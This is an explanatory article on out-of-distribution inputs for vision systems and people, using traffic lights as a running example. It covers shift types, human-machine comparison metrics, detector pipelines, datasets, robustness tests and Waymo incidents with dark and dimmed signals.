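# How machine-learning systems and people handle unfamiliar inputs: the case of traffic lights

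## What makes an input unfamiliar to a network, and to a person?

A traffic light uses a small code of coloured lamps to control who may enter a junction. Human drivers learn the code in lessons and then see it daily for years. Self-driving cars, and some driver-assistance systems, read it from camera images with a neural network, a program whose adjustable numbers engineers tune on labelled pictures until its answers match the labels. Most people would expect a person to work out what an unfamiliar signal means and a network to misread it. Testing this requires a definition of "unfamiliar" that applies to both, which is harder to find than it seems.

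### One traffic light in five versions

An ordinary traffic light has red, amber and green lamps in a column, with red at the top. It could be altered by laying the housing on its side, mounting it upside down so that green is on top, cutting its power, or unbolting it and carrying it along the motorway on a lorry. A driver or system has four tasks in coping with any of these versions: finding the light in the scene; reading its signal state, which is what the light is showing, such as red, green, a flashing arrow or nothing; knowing what that state means for a vehicle in this lane; and acting.

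| Version | Finding the light | Reading its state | Knowing what it means for this lane | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, vertical | Usual outline in the usual place | Colour and position agree | The ordinary code | Stop or go |
| Horizontal | Outline wider than it is tall | Colour still works; "top" and "bottom" do not | The ordinary code | Stop or go |
| Inverted | Usual outline | Colour and position point to opposite answers | The ordinary code, by colour | Stop or go |
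| Dark | No glow to pick out | The state is "nothing", easily confused with "no light here" | Depends on the local rule for failed signals | Slow down or stop, then follow that rule |
| On a lorry | Easy, at close range | Easy | It governs no lane | Drive on as if it were not there |

The problem falls in a different column in each case. With the inverted light, the problem is in the reading, since a driver or system that relies on lamp position will mistake red for green. With the lorry, the problem is in the acting, since a system that finds and reads the lights perfectly may then brake on an open motorway. A driver who doubts their own reading can slow down rather than trust it, and so can a car if its software gives a usable signal of doubt, which depends on calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy).

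Safety engineers divide the work in much the same way. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe autonomous machines in four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the scene, perception software turns the recording into concepts, planning software picks a course of action, and controllers carry it out. Finding the light and reading it both belong to "understand". Working out what the light means for a particular lane falls somewhere between "understand" and "decide", and it can't be done from a close-up of the lamps.

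### Training data and the ways it can stop matching the world

A network learns from labelled pictures called its training set. Engineers then test it on other pictures, the test set, that it was not trained on. The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs from which the training examples came. If a fleet of cars films one city for a year, the footage might show upright lights in daylight in most frames, a horizontal light in one frame out of several thousand, and an inverted light in none. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the inputs the system receives in use. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is of a kind that the training distribution rarely or never contains.

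*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input, Y is its correct label, and P is the probability of the pair. This equality is hard to achieve even for people who are trying. In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) tested twelve well-known but now old networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and compared their accuracy on the official validation pictures with their accuracy on a newer set that other researchers had gathered by the same conventions. Every network lost between 11.8 and 13.6 percentage points; the best fell from 79.3% to 67.5%. Rohlfs attributes the loss to overfitting, because years of choosing designs by their score on the official pictures had fitted the designs to those pictures. But slightly harder pictures in the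 newer set would produce the same drop, and the figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Shifts come in kinds, and for traffic lights it matters a good deal which kind one has.

Sometimes only the look of the inputs changes. This is usually called covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the rule linking picture to label, stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to recognize dogs from pictures of them on grass and is then shown one in a raincoat against a dark background. Hodge and colleagues describe a network trained on daytime images and used at night. The horizontal traffic light is another example, since a red light is still labeled red.

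Sometimes an input looks the same but its meaning changes. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City the same turn is illegal unless a sign allows it, even though the two lights can look identical. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this concept shift and notes that it can occur where classes depend on a frame of reference, a description that fits traffic law. The light on the lorry is a similar case if the label records what the car must do rather than which lamp is lit.

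Sometimes the input belongs to a category for which the network has no label. Tamang and colleagues' survey gives the example of a fox shown to a network that has labels only for cats and dogs. A traffic light with a fourth, white lamp would pose the same problem for a network whose only answers are red, amber, green and off. The survey groups changed meanings and new categories together as "semantic shift". It seems better to separate them here, because the network's possible answers include the right one in the New York case but not in the case of the white lamp.

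In most work, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) refers to new categories, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, and only some work uses it for a change in appearance. A method with excellent results at "OOD detection" may therefore never have been tested on a known object in an unusual form.

In the usual setting, according to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), whether an input counts as OOD depends on the task and the training data, not on what the network does with it. A network can therefore read an inverted light correctly and misread an ordinary one. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three situations for a road-sign detector: a Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe, a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images, and a sign that the training images covered but the network failed to learn. All three may lead to the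 same error on the road, but only the Chinese sign lies outside the conditions for which the engineers designed the car.

### Degraded images and altered objects

Independently of these distinctions, an unfamiliar input can be a degraded image or an altered object. A degraded image shows an ordinary object made harder to see by noise, blur, occlusion or similar changes, such as a standard traffic light in thick fog. An altered object is clearly visible, but its design, parts or pose differ from the familiar ones, as with an inverted light at noon or any other redesigned traffic light.

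Fog and an inverted light both count as changes of look, but handling them takes different abilities. Fog removes information, so a person or network has to rely on what is left. An inverted light is fully visible, so a sharper camera would not help, and the person or network has to give weight to the right feature and ignore a habit. There is no obvious reason why skill at one should bring skill at the other. This matters because laboratory comparisons of people and networks rely heavily on degraded images, which researchers can produce by the thousand at carefully controlled levels, while redesigned objects take more work to produce.

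### What "unfamiliar" could mean for a person

For a network, then, unfamiliarity is at least in principle a matter of record. The training set sits on a disk, and one can compute how far new inputs lie from it. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, list several statistical distances that do the job. They also describe the human side, where generalising rests on a lifetime of observed regularities. Nobody has kept the file. A driver who has never seen an inverted traffic light has seen upside-down pictures and badly hung signs, and has perhaps put a battery in the wrong way round, and there is no telling which of these count as practice. Strictly speaking, "out-of-distribution" has no direct meaning for a person. (It is losing some of its meaning for the largest models as well, since, as Ilievski and colleagues remark, their makers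 are not open about the training data.)

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose a way round this. They leave people's experience alone and grade images by how far human accuracy falls. Their data come from an existing benchmark, *modelvshuman*, in which people sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories such as car, dog and oven. Each picture stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds, and a burst of visual noise followed to cut off further processing. Some pictures were clean, and others had lost contrast, gained noise or undergone some other distortion, at several strengths. For every combination of distortion and strength, Xu and colleagues compute an OOD score, using a standard measure of effect size called Glass's delta:

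Δ = (l_d − l_ud) / s_ud

The letter l stands for an accuracy after a logit transformation, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the share of correct answers. l_d is the mean of these values on the distorted pictures, l_ud is their mean on the undistorted ones, and s_ud is their standard deviation on the undistorted ones. The logit is useful because accuracies on undistorted pictures bunch up just under 100%, and it stretches that end of the scale. A fall from 95% to 90% therefore counts for more than three times as much as a fall from 60% to 55%.

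In Xu and colleagues' data, the undistorted pictures have a mean logit of 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% correct, and a standard deviation of 0.28. Suppose four people look at slightly blurred pictures and each gets 75% right. The logit of 0.75 is 1.10, so the score is (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. If a stronger blur lowers everyone's accuracy to 50%, the logit is 0 and the score is about −7.6. Random guessing among 16 categories would give a score of about −17.

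What this buys is a common unit. A filter that strips out everything except fine detail and a filter that blurs fine detail away give pictures that look nothing alike, yet at certain settings they cost people about the same accuracy, and the score puts them side by side. When Xu and colleagues fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores of all their conditions, four curves gave the best fit, and they treat these as four regimes:

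- **Reference:** clean or barely altered pictures.
- **Near-OOD:** accuracy drops moderately.
- **Far-OOD:** accuracy drops further, at rates that differ from one distortion to the next. This group is the most diffuse, probably because few of the tested conditions fall into it.
- **Extreme-OOD:** people perform at chance level. Xu and colleagues leave these pictures out when they compare people with networks, since there is little to learn from two parties guessing.

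There is some evidence that the grouping is more than a convenient way to divide the numbers. People's patterns of confusion (which categories they mistook for which) were clearly more similar within a regime than within a type of distortion. The families of network that err most like people also differ between the near and far regimes.

Still, the score measures difficulty, which is not quite the same as unfamiliarity. Every driver knows fog, yet fog would score badly. A traffic light of a design that nobody has seen before might be so easy to read that it scores close to zero. Of the benchmark's 65 distorted conditions, seven caused no statistically significant change in accuracy, including line drawings and whole pictures rotated 90 degrees in either direction. Turning pictures upside down did cause a significant change. With only four people per condition, a modest drop could easily go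 unnoticed, so this is weak evidence about rotation, and weaker still about traffic lights on their sides. But it does suggest that the scale suits degraded images, which make up most of the benchmark, better than it suits altered objects.

Machine-learning researchers also use difficulty to describe how unfamiliar an input is, but more loosely. According to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), the field's terms "near" and "far" shift mostly reflect how hard the shift is, not a strict distance between inputs. Xu and colleagues are more specific because they assign a number to how difficult an input is for people. Getting that number requires an experiment, so to place the inverted traffic light on their scale, someone has to show it to people and count the mistakes.

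### Two rules for a fair comparison

People and networks should get the same images and the same answer options, but it is easy to break this rule without noticing. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who answered correctly fell suddenly by 0.71. On the same crops, the drop for computer vision was only 0.14, and Ullman's group concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search, but stopped cropping when a network failed rather than when people did. The network's drop was 0.99. The supposed difference between people and machines had come from testing both on images selected by where people failed.

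The same thing could happen with traffic lights. If someone collects lights that fooled a car's camera and then shows them to people, the people will do better, partly because the lights were chosen for having fooled the camera. The answer options can also affect the result, because a person who is free to reply "that one is on a lorry" is taking a different test from a network that must choose between red, amber and green.

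The other rule is to judge a network's agreement with people against the agreement between people, which serves as the ceiling. Comparisons of this kind often use error consistency, which measures how far two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp), where p_obs is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If two observers each miss ten pictures out of a hundred and have five of those misses in common, they agree on 90 pictures, chance would give 82, and κ is 0.44. The maximum is 1, but *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of people on *modelvshuman* average only 0.43. Xu and colleagues therefore divide a network's agreement with people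 by the agreement between people.

"Ceiling" is slightly too strong a word, because Wolff and colleagues calculate that an ideal set of answers could reach 0.674 on the benchmark. People differ in idiosyncratic ways, so an observer in the middle of the group can agree with each member better than the members agree among themselves. Pairwise values also vary widely, from 0.15 to 0.81 with a mean of 0.489 for ten people naming objects from black silhouettes (Athreya and Malladi, 2026, *More Accurate, Less Human*).

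After testing 31 models, Xu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no model approaches the level of agreement between people. By August, Athreya and Malladi had tested 45 models on the same silhouettes, with the same 16 answer options that people had, and found four commercial models that agreed with people as much as people agree with each other. Another 30 models were more accurate than people but did not reach that level of agreement. They made their mistakes on different silhouettes than people did.

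## How do machines read traffic lights, and which lights do they misread?

A self-driving car usually reads traffic lights with a series of components: neural networks, rules, a map and a short memory of recent frames. Each depends on assumptions about how a traffic light looks or behaves. A network may read an unusual light correctly but a rule can then mishandle it, or the network may misread the light without causing harm because the car rejects readings that conflict with its map.

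### From camera frame to decision

Machines first use a detector, a network that draws a box around each traffic light it finds in a camera frame. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020) explains how a common type, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), works. The SSD converts the frame into several grids, using fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. At every grid cell, it tries a few boxes of preset proportions, shifts and resizes them to fit, and scores each one for red, yellow, green, off and background. Where boxes overlap, it keeps the one with the highest score.

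The proportions of the preset boxes favour some traffic-light designs. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector whose designers obtained the presets by clustering the boxes in their training data. If nearly all the training lights are tall and narrow, the presets will be too. The detector can still stretch a preset box to fit a horizontal light, but it has had little training in doing so.

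Many detectors, including SSD, read the signal state in the same pass that locates the light, while others send the contents of each box to a second program. The method used to read the state could determine whether a system reads an inverted light correctly. A neural network receives an image of the whole housing and can use the glowing lamp's colour, its position, or both. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) mentions a system that instead compares the colour with fixed thresholds and ignores position.

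A program that reads traffic lights picks each answer from a fixed list. Polley and colleagues' detector, trained on German lights, has 20 possible answers. Nineteen pair a colour state (red, yellow, red-yellow or green) with a plain circle or one of four arrows. One further pairing never occurs in the data, and the twentieth answer is "off". On test drives in Karlsruhe, the detector almost always got the colour right, but it labelled two-way arrows, which were missing from its training data, as circles or straight arrows. A plain circle normally applies to every direction, so a mistake about the symbol can make the program misjudge which cars the light applies to.

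The car must also identify which light applies to its lane. Polley and colleagues use a small program that finds the arrows painted in the car's lane and matches them to the arrows on the lights. On their German test pictures, it correctly identified whether a light applied 96% of the time. It did poorly in the Karlsruhe drives, and they concluded that it needed retraining on data from the new car.

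A more common solution is to map the lights in advance. Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, recorded the three-dimensional position of every light that governs a given route through Vitória, Brazil. When their car comes within 100 metres of a light, the software calculates where it should appear in the camera image. The software discards any detection box whose centre is more than about 1.5 metres from an expected position, measured at the light's distance, and takes the light's state from the nearest remaining box.

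So far each frame stands alone, which isn't enough for a flashing signal, because half the frames show a dark lamp. Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023), in *aUToLights*, built a system with memory for a competition car at the University of Toronto. They use a hidden Markov model, which keeps a running probability for each state and updates it at every frame:

α_t ∝ c_t ⊙ (Aᵀ α_{t−1})

α_t is the list of probabilities at frame t, and A is a table of how likely each state is to follow each other state. The list c_t holds the evidence from the current frame. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and ∝ means rescaling the result to add up to 1.

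Suppose the model gives a light a 100% probability of being red, and the table gives red a 95% chance of staying red, a 5% chance of turning green and no chance of turning yellow. The detector then reports yellow, with evidence of 0.80 for yellow, 0.15 for red and 0.05 for green. Multiplying each chance by the evidence gives 0 for yellow, 0.1425 for red and 0.0025 for green, so after rescaling the model still gives red a 98% probability. This is useful if the yellow reading was a glitch, but the model would also overrule, at least for a while, a correct yellow reading from a redesigned signal that went from red to yellow. German lights already break the North American pattern by showing red and yellow together, a state that Wu and colleagues' classes do not include.

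The software uses a simpler rule to detect flashing. It counts lit and dark frames and reports a flashing signal if their proportions fit US federal rules, which require the lamp to be lit for between half and two-thirds of each cycle. A signal that blinked briefly once a second would fail this test.

Tracking lights across frames raised the share of correct readings from 92.8% to 96.0%. Some of that gain comes from how Wu and colleagues built the test. They included lights hidden behind obstacles, and they counted "flashing" as the right answer even in frames where the lamp was dark, although a program that processes only one frame cannot detect that a dark lamp is flashing.

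### What the map can and cannot catch

The map also helps when the detector finds nothing. If the map has a light nearby but no box survives, Possatti and colleagues' software outputs "off", and the car slows down and stops if necessary. This protects the car at any mapped light that the detector misses, whether the light has lost power, is hidden behind a truck or has a design that the network doesn't recognise. The map doesn't protect against misreadings. If the detector reads an inverted red light as green, the box is still where the map predicts, and the car drives on. On the longest test route, the software labelled 12 of 1,025 frames with a red light as green, and these errors were brief and occurred at long range.

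Wu and colleagues rely less on the map, because roadworks and new installations make maps outdated. Their system doesn't track a mapped light unless a detected box matches it. If a detection matches nothing on the map, the system treats it as a new light after two consecutive frames. It estimates the new light's distance from its apparent size, assuming that all traffic lights have a standard physical size, so a light of half that height would seem twice as far away as it is.

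Neither policy is best for every unusual light. Possatti and colleagues' car would ignore traffic lights on the back of a lorry, unless the lorry was next to a mapped position, while Wu and colleagues' car would presumably accept them as newly installed. At a new, unmapped junction, Wu and colleagues' car would do better, because it would presumably accept the real lights that Possatti and colleagues' car would ignore.

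The map also depends on the detector. Possatti and colleagues made theirs by running the detector over a recorded drive, measuring the positions of the detected lights with a laser scanner, and deleting false detections by hand. In *VALUE*, Dabisias, Ruffaldi and colleagues (2020) did without hand labelling. They ran a detector over some 372,000 street images from San Francisco and New York and used a voting method to work out from the detections where the lights stood. In New York this located 1,560 lights and missed 172. A light that the detector fails to recognise could be missing from such a map as well, and then neither the map nor the detector would cause the car to stop for it.

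### What the training pictures contain

Most published work draws on a few public collections of pictures, most often LISA, Bosch and DriveU, which Pavlitska and colleagues compare in their survey. *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection* (Gautam and Kumar, 2022) added pictures from two Indian cities, and Wu and colleagues published the pictures they took on test tracks.

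| Dataset | Place | Images | Orientation and lamp count | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (2016) | United States | 43,007 | No separate labels | Go, warning and stop, some with arrows; no "off" |
| Bosch (2017) | California | 13,427 | No separate labels | Colours, arrows and "off" for training; only red, yellow, green and "off" for testing |
| DriveU (2018, extended 2021) | 11 German cities | 40,979 | Labels for horizontal or vertical and for number of lamps | Red, yellow, green, red-yellow and "off", with many symbols |
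| S²TLD (2022) | China | 5,786 | No separate labels | Red, yellow, green, "off" and "wait" |
| Indian Roads Dataset (2022) | New Delhi, Chandigarh | About 3,000 | Suspended lights in one city, pole-mounted in the other | Red, yellow, green, green arrow, timer; no "off" |
| aUToLights (2023) | Test tracks in Ontario and Michigan | About 10,000 for testing | Lamp count forms part of the class | Steady colours, left arrows, flashing yellow arrow; "off" for one type only |

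DriveU has by far the most detailed labels, which form 620 combinations. It is the only one of the six datasets in which a researcher could pick out all the horizontal lights and score them separately. Only some datasets have a label for dark lights. The Indian dataset has none, although Gautam and Kumar name non-working signals as one of the problems of Indian roads.

*Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists the newer datasets ATLAS, a 2025 benchmark filmed with several cameras of different fields of view, and VZC-TLD, which a 2026 study used to predict both the state of a light and its relevance to the car. It also lists a 2025 study of flashing signals. But seven of the 19 traffic-light studies it tabulates used only private data, so outsiders cannot check which designs those networks had seen.

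Engineers then filter the data before training. Possatti and colleagues removed the pedestrian and cyclist lights from DriveU and kept only the remaining lights that were lit, faced the car and had at least three lamps. They also merged yellow with red because there were too few yellow examples to learn from. According to Polley and colleagues, the filtering cut the number of red and green lights in the test pictures from 39,384 to 23,550. Another group dropped small, distant lights and rare symbols, which reduced its test set from 12,453 images to 6,653. Polley and colleagues kept the small lights and those facing other ways, but left out tram signals and any light whose state or symbol the labellers had marked as unknown.

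Each of these decisions makes sense, since a car should not obey a pedestrian light, but together they remove many of the unusual lights that DriveU's labellers recorded. Possatti and colleagues' detector never saw a labelled example of a dark light or a two-lamp light. Its "off" answer comes entirely from the map. The same filter applied to the test pictures, so the detector's score on DriveU does not measure how well it reads the lights that the filter removed.

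### Tests in new places

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A value of 0.5 or more normally counts as a detection. For a light 10 pixels wide and 30 tall, a same-sized box shifted 3 pixels sideways scores 0.54 and passes, while one shifted 5 pixels scores 0.33 and fails. Recall is the share of real lights that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Average precision combines the two across all confidence levels, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that score over the classes, with a maximum of 1.

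Detectors score much higher when the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures. Polley and colleagues trained detectors on the Bosch and LISA datasets. The detectors scored up to 0.95 on pictures set aside from the training footage, in line with earlier publications, but the best scores on separate test footage from the same datasets were around 0.65. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, which probably explains much of the difference. A high published score may show only that a detector can recognise the same lights a fraction of a second later.

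In an early test in other cities, first presented at a 2018 conference, Dabisias and colleagues trained a detector only on Bosch pictures. It found 90% of the lights in Bosch's test set and 85% of those in their own pictures from San Francisco and New York. The test was mild because Bosch's pictures come from the San Francisco Bay Area, so every light in the comparison was American. The cameras, the surroundings and the apparent size of the lights also differed, so the small drop of five points may have nothing to do with the design of the lights.

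Polley and colleagues found a much larger drop within Germany. Their detector, trained on DriveU, scored an mAP of 0.28 in Karlsruhe. After further training on pictures from the new car, it scored 0.959 on a drive from a different season. Even before that training, it got the colours right almost every time. The first score was low because the detector confused symbols at a distance, had no training examples of some arrows, and drew many boxes where there were no lights. The camera was also different. Since mAP gives every class equal weight, a few rare arrows can lower it a lot.

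A detector may do worse on foreign traffic lights for reasons other than their design. Possatti and colleagues trained a detector on German and American pictures. Its average precision was 86% on German test pictures, 55% on Brazilian ones and only 51% on American ones, although its training had included American lights. The low Brazilian score could come from unfamiliar lights, or from whatever made the American pictures hard.

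Gautam and Kumar's Indian dataset includes pole-mounted traffic lights in Chandigarh and overhead lights in New Delhi. They reported 97.23% accuracy for a model trained and tested on their own pictures. They did not report results for a model trained in one city and tested in the other, which would have shown how the difference in mounting affects accuracy.

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a better design. It leaves a whole region out of training, including pictures of that region from other datasets, and then tests on that region. The same could be done for traffic lights with the collections in the table, though cameras would still differ between countries.

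### Scoring how unusual a light is

Another approach is to measure the novelty of each light. Shekar, Lake and colleagues (2022), in *Novelty-based Generalization Evaluation for Traffic Light Detection*, cut every light out of the training pictures and trained a network to compress each cut-out into 32 numbers. They then estimated how densely the training lights are packed in the space defined by those numbers. A test light counts as novel if few or no training lights lie near it in that space.

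To test the method, the researchers removed all lights of one colour from the training set, added some to the test set, and measured how well several scoring methods detected them. They chose kernel density estimation. Another method did slightly better at first but produced more false alarms as the number of novel lights grew.

The novelty scores then serve as weights:

G = Σ nᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

Here n is a light's novelty and L is the detector's error on that light, from 0 to 1. If a detector has an error of 0.1 on an ordinary light and 0.8 on a strange one, the plain average of 1 − L is 0.55. If the strange light counts four times as much, the weighted average, G, is (0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 5, or 0.34.

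The weighting can change which detector scores higher. On a selection of Bosch lights with equal numbers of low, medium and high novelty, SSD had higher plain accuracy than another detector, Faster R-CNN (0.65 to 0.60), but a lower G (0.23 to 0.33). An engineer who chose by accuracy alone could therefore pick the detector that copes worse with unusual lights. On DriveU, Faster R-CNN scored higher on both measures.

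The score does not indicate why a cut-out is novel. A cut-out may lie in an empty region because the light has a rare design, or because it is an ordinary light in deep shadow. The method therefore mixes altered objects with degraded images, as those terms are used above. It also measures only whether the detector finds a light, and the detector could find an inverted light whose colour is then misread.

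Gou and colleagues use a similar compressed description to generate new test lights. Their system learns features such as colour, brightness and background from cut-outs of real lights, then searches for combinations that make a detector fail. This can expose weaknesses that the original test pictures miss. Because the features come from the training lights, the search is better suited to finding a very dark red light than to producing a new kind of signal.

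### Turning lights on their side

In the most direct test of an altered design, *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors on LISA and on Bosch, then edited the test pictures in twelve ways. Some edits imitated weather, such as rain and fog, and others imitated camera faults, such as motion blur. Five changed the lights themselves by recolouring, moving, adding, shrinking or rotating them. To rotate a light, the software cut it out, filled the hole, turned the light by 90 degrees and pasted it back, always with red at the top of a vertical light or on the left of a horizontal one.

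Rotation reduced mAP the most of the twelve edits, by 63.9% on average, compared with 63.5% for motion blur and 50.3% for fog. The mAP of YOLOX, one of the better detectors, fell from 0.624 to 0.160 on LISA.

The figure makes the loss from rotation look worse than it is, partly because some of that loss probably comes from damage done by editing the pictures. Moving, adding and recolouring lights also involve cutting and pasting, and going by the averages Lu and colleagues give, each of those edits lowered the detectors' performance by about 34%. Student judges found at least 32% of the rotated pictures unnatural, although removing unnatural pictures made little difference to the detectors' performance overall.

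The other is the scoring. If a detector reads a horizontal light correctly but draws the tall box it has learned to draw, the scoring can count the light as a miss. For a light of 30 by 10 pixels, the overlap with the correct box is only 0.2, which is too low to pass. Lu and colleagues found boxes of badly wrong shape among the errors, along with missed lights and wrong labels. A car whose detector draws a wrongly shaped box might still stop at the red light. The 63.9% is therefore good evidence that rotation disrupts detectors, but it is not the share of horizontal lights that a car would misread.

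Lu and colleagues added a fifth of the rotated training pictures to the original set and retrained the detectors. Scores on rotated test lights roughly tripled on LISA and more than doubled on Bosch, while scores on ordinary lights stayed about the same. Adding examples can largely fix the problem, but only for variants that engineers already know about.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, doesn't need a fixed list of classes. An engineer can ask it in words whether there is a traffic light ahead, and in principle it could answer that there is one and it is upside down. In *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025), Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues asked several models a simpler question. They showed the models one frame from each of 257 German street scenes and asked whether it contained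 a traffic light for the car. The models included GPT-4 Vision and versions of the open model LLaVA, and none had extra training for the task.

The best of the vision-language models, CogAgent, was right about 93% of the time. The models generally did well in daylight, but in the dark they often mistook red tail lights or illuminated signs for traffic lights. When Lu and colleagues altered the weather or the camera settings, some of their conventional detectors also mistook tail lights for traffic lights. So broad training on pictures and text did not remove an error that specialised detectors also make. In a conventional system, a map would catch many of these errors, because a tail light is rarely where a traffic light should be. A map can't be used to check a bare "yes" from a vision-language model, because the answer doesn't include a position.

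These models are several generations older than those of late 2026, and the error rate may have fallen considerably since. The experiment also tested only whether the models could tell if a light was present. It did not test whether they could identify the colour or arrow, or interpret an unusual signal, where broad knowledge should help a model most.

### The variants without a score

Among altered designs, the effect of orientation has been measured directly, on edited pictures, and a few failures on unfamiliar arrows have been documented. Tests across cities and countries have produced several figures, but none separates the effect of the lights' design from the effects of the camera and the scenery. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues still listed rare arrows, flashing states and regional differences in signal design as open problems.

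Several datasets label dark lights, but studies tend to include them in an average rather than report them separately. Polley and colleagues, for instance, give separate scores for red, yellow and green circles but none for "off". No dataset in the table has a label for a newly invented signal, such as the white lamp imagined earlier, so a conventional detector would either misread it or miss it, leaving the system to rely on the map.

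None of the tests described here includes an inverted light, though some detectors' training data may have included one. Wu and colleagues flipped some of their training pictures to add variety. If they flipped them top to bottom, those pictures showed lights with green above red, but they give no separate result for such lights.

Their tracking step could in principle reveal the problem. A detector that uses only lamp position would report an inverted light as changing from red to yellow to green. No North American signal follows that sequence, so it would be a strong clue to the error. But the filter treats an impossible change as a detector error and smooths it out. The system would need an extra rule to treat the change as a warning.

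The missing experiment, a test on inverted traffic lights, would be easy to run. Lu and colleagues turned red lamps green and green lamps red in their pictures, then flipped each light upside down to put red back at the top. Without the flip, each picture would have shown an inverted traffic light.

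## What have self-driving cars done at unusual traffic lights?

Self-driving cars on public roads have encountered thousands of dark traffic lights, a light that was very dim from one lane, and traffic lights on the back of a lorry. Most of the well-documented cases involve Waymo and Tesla. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving, software that steers and brakes while a person in the driver's seat supervises. Where the cause of a failure is known, the car had usually detected the signal, but something went wrong afterwards.

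### Dark lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also blocked streets. Fortune reported that some put on their hazard lights and stopped before the junction, and others stopped in the middle of it.

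Waymo (2026) explained the stops in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. At a dark light, a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, then waits for an answer. For the first few hours of the outage, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark lights. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The company later told a city hearing that it has about 70 people on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

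The cars seem to have managed the first three of the four tasks set out earlier: finding the light, reading it, and knowing what it means for the lane. They failed at the fourth, acting, because the software did not always act on its own answer. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that a badly managed queue of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a blocked car's request first would not have freed it.

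This account may understate the cameras' difficulty in recognizing the unlit lights. The sun set at about 5 pm that day, and an unlit traffic light is much harder to see at night in a street without power than in daylight, so the cars' readings of the lights may have become less certain. Waymo's filing does not discuss nightfall, and heavier traffic could also explain the surge. CBS News gave another explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo, whereas Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

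According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The authority also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so that figure is probably the number of stops.

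Many of those stops may have had nothing to do with dark lights, since the count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark light, there would have been fewer than 23 stops for every 100 dark lights crossed. Waymo has not given the true proportion, which is lower. Still, SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation.

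Waymo's product director explained to Wang (2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*) that the company can now tell its cars when a region has lost power, so they don't need to contact a remote worker at dark lights. This should prevent a similar backlog, but it also removes a check that could catch a car mistaking a working light in the region for a dark one.

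### A dim red light in Dallas

In May 2026 a driver in Dallas filmed a Waymo car entering a busy junction on Irving Boulevard against a red light. Other drivers avoided it and nobody was hurt. The witness said the car kept edging forward as if to turn, then drove out into traffic. According to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, Waymo said the light was "heavily dimmed" when viewed from the right-turn lane.

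If that is right, the car failed to read the signal or failed to detect it. Waymo did not say whether the software took the light for green, took it for dark or missed it. If the software took it for dark, the car would have treated the intersection as a four-way stop, where it may go after stopping and yielding. The witness's description is consistent with that, but also with the car trying to turn right.

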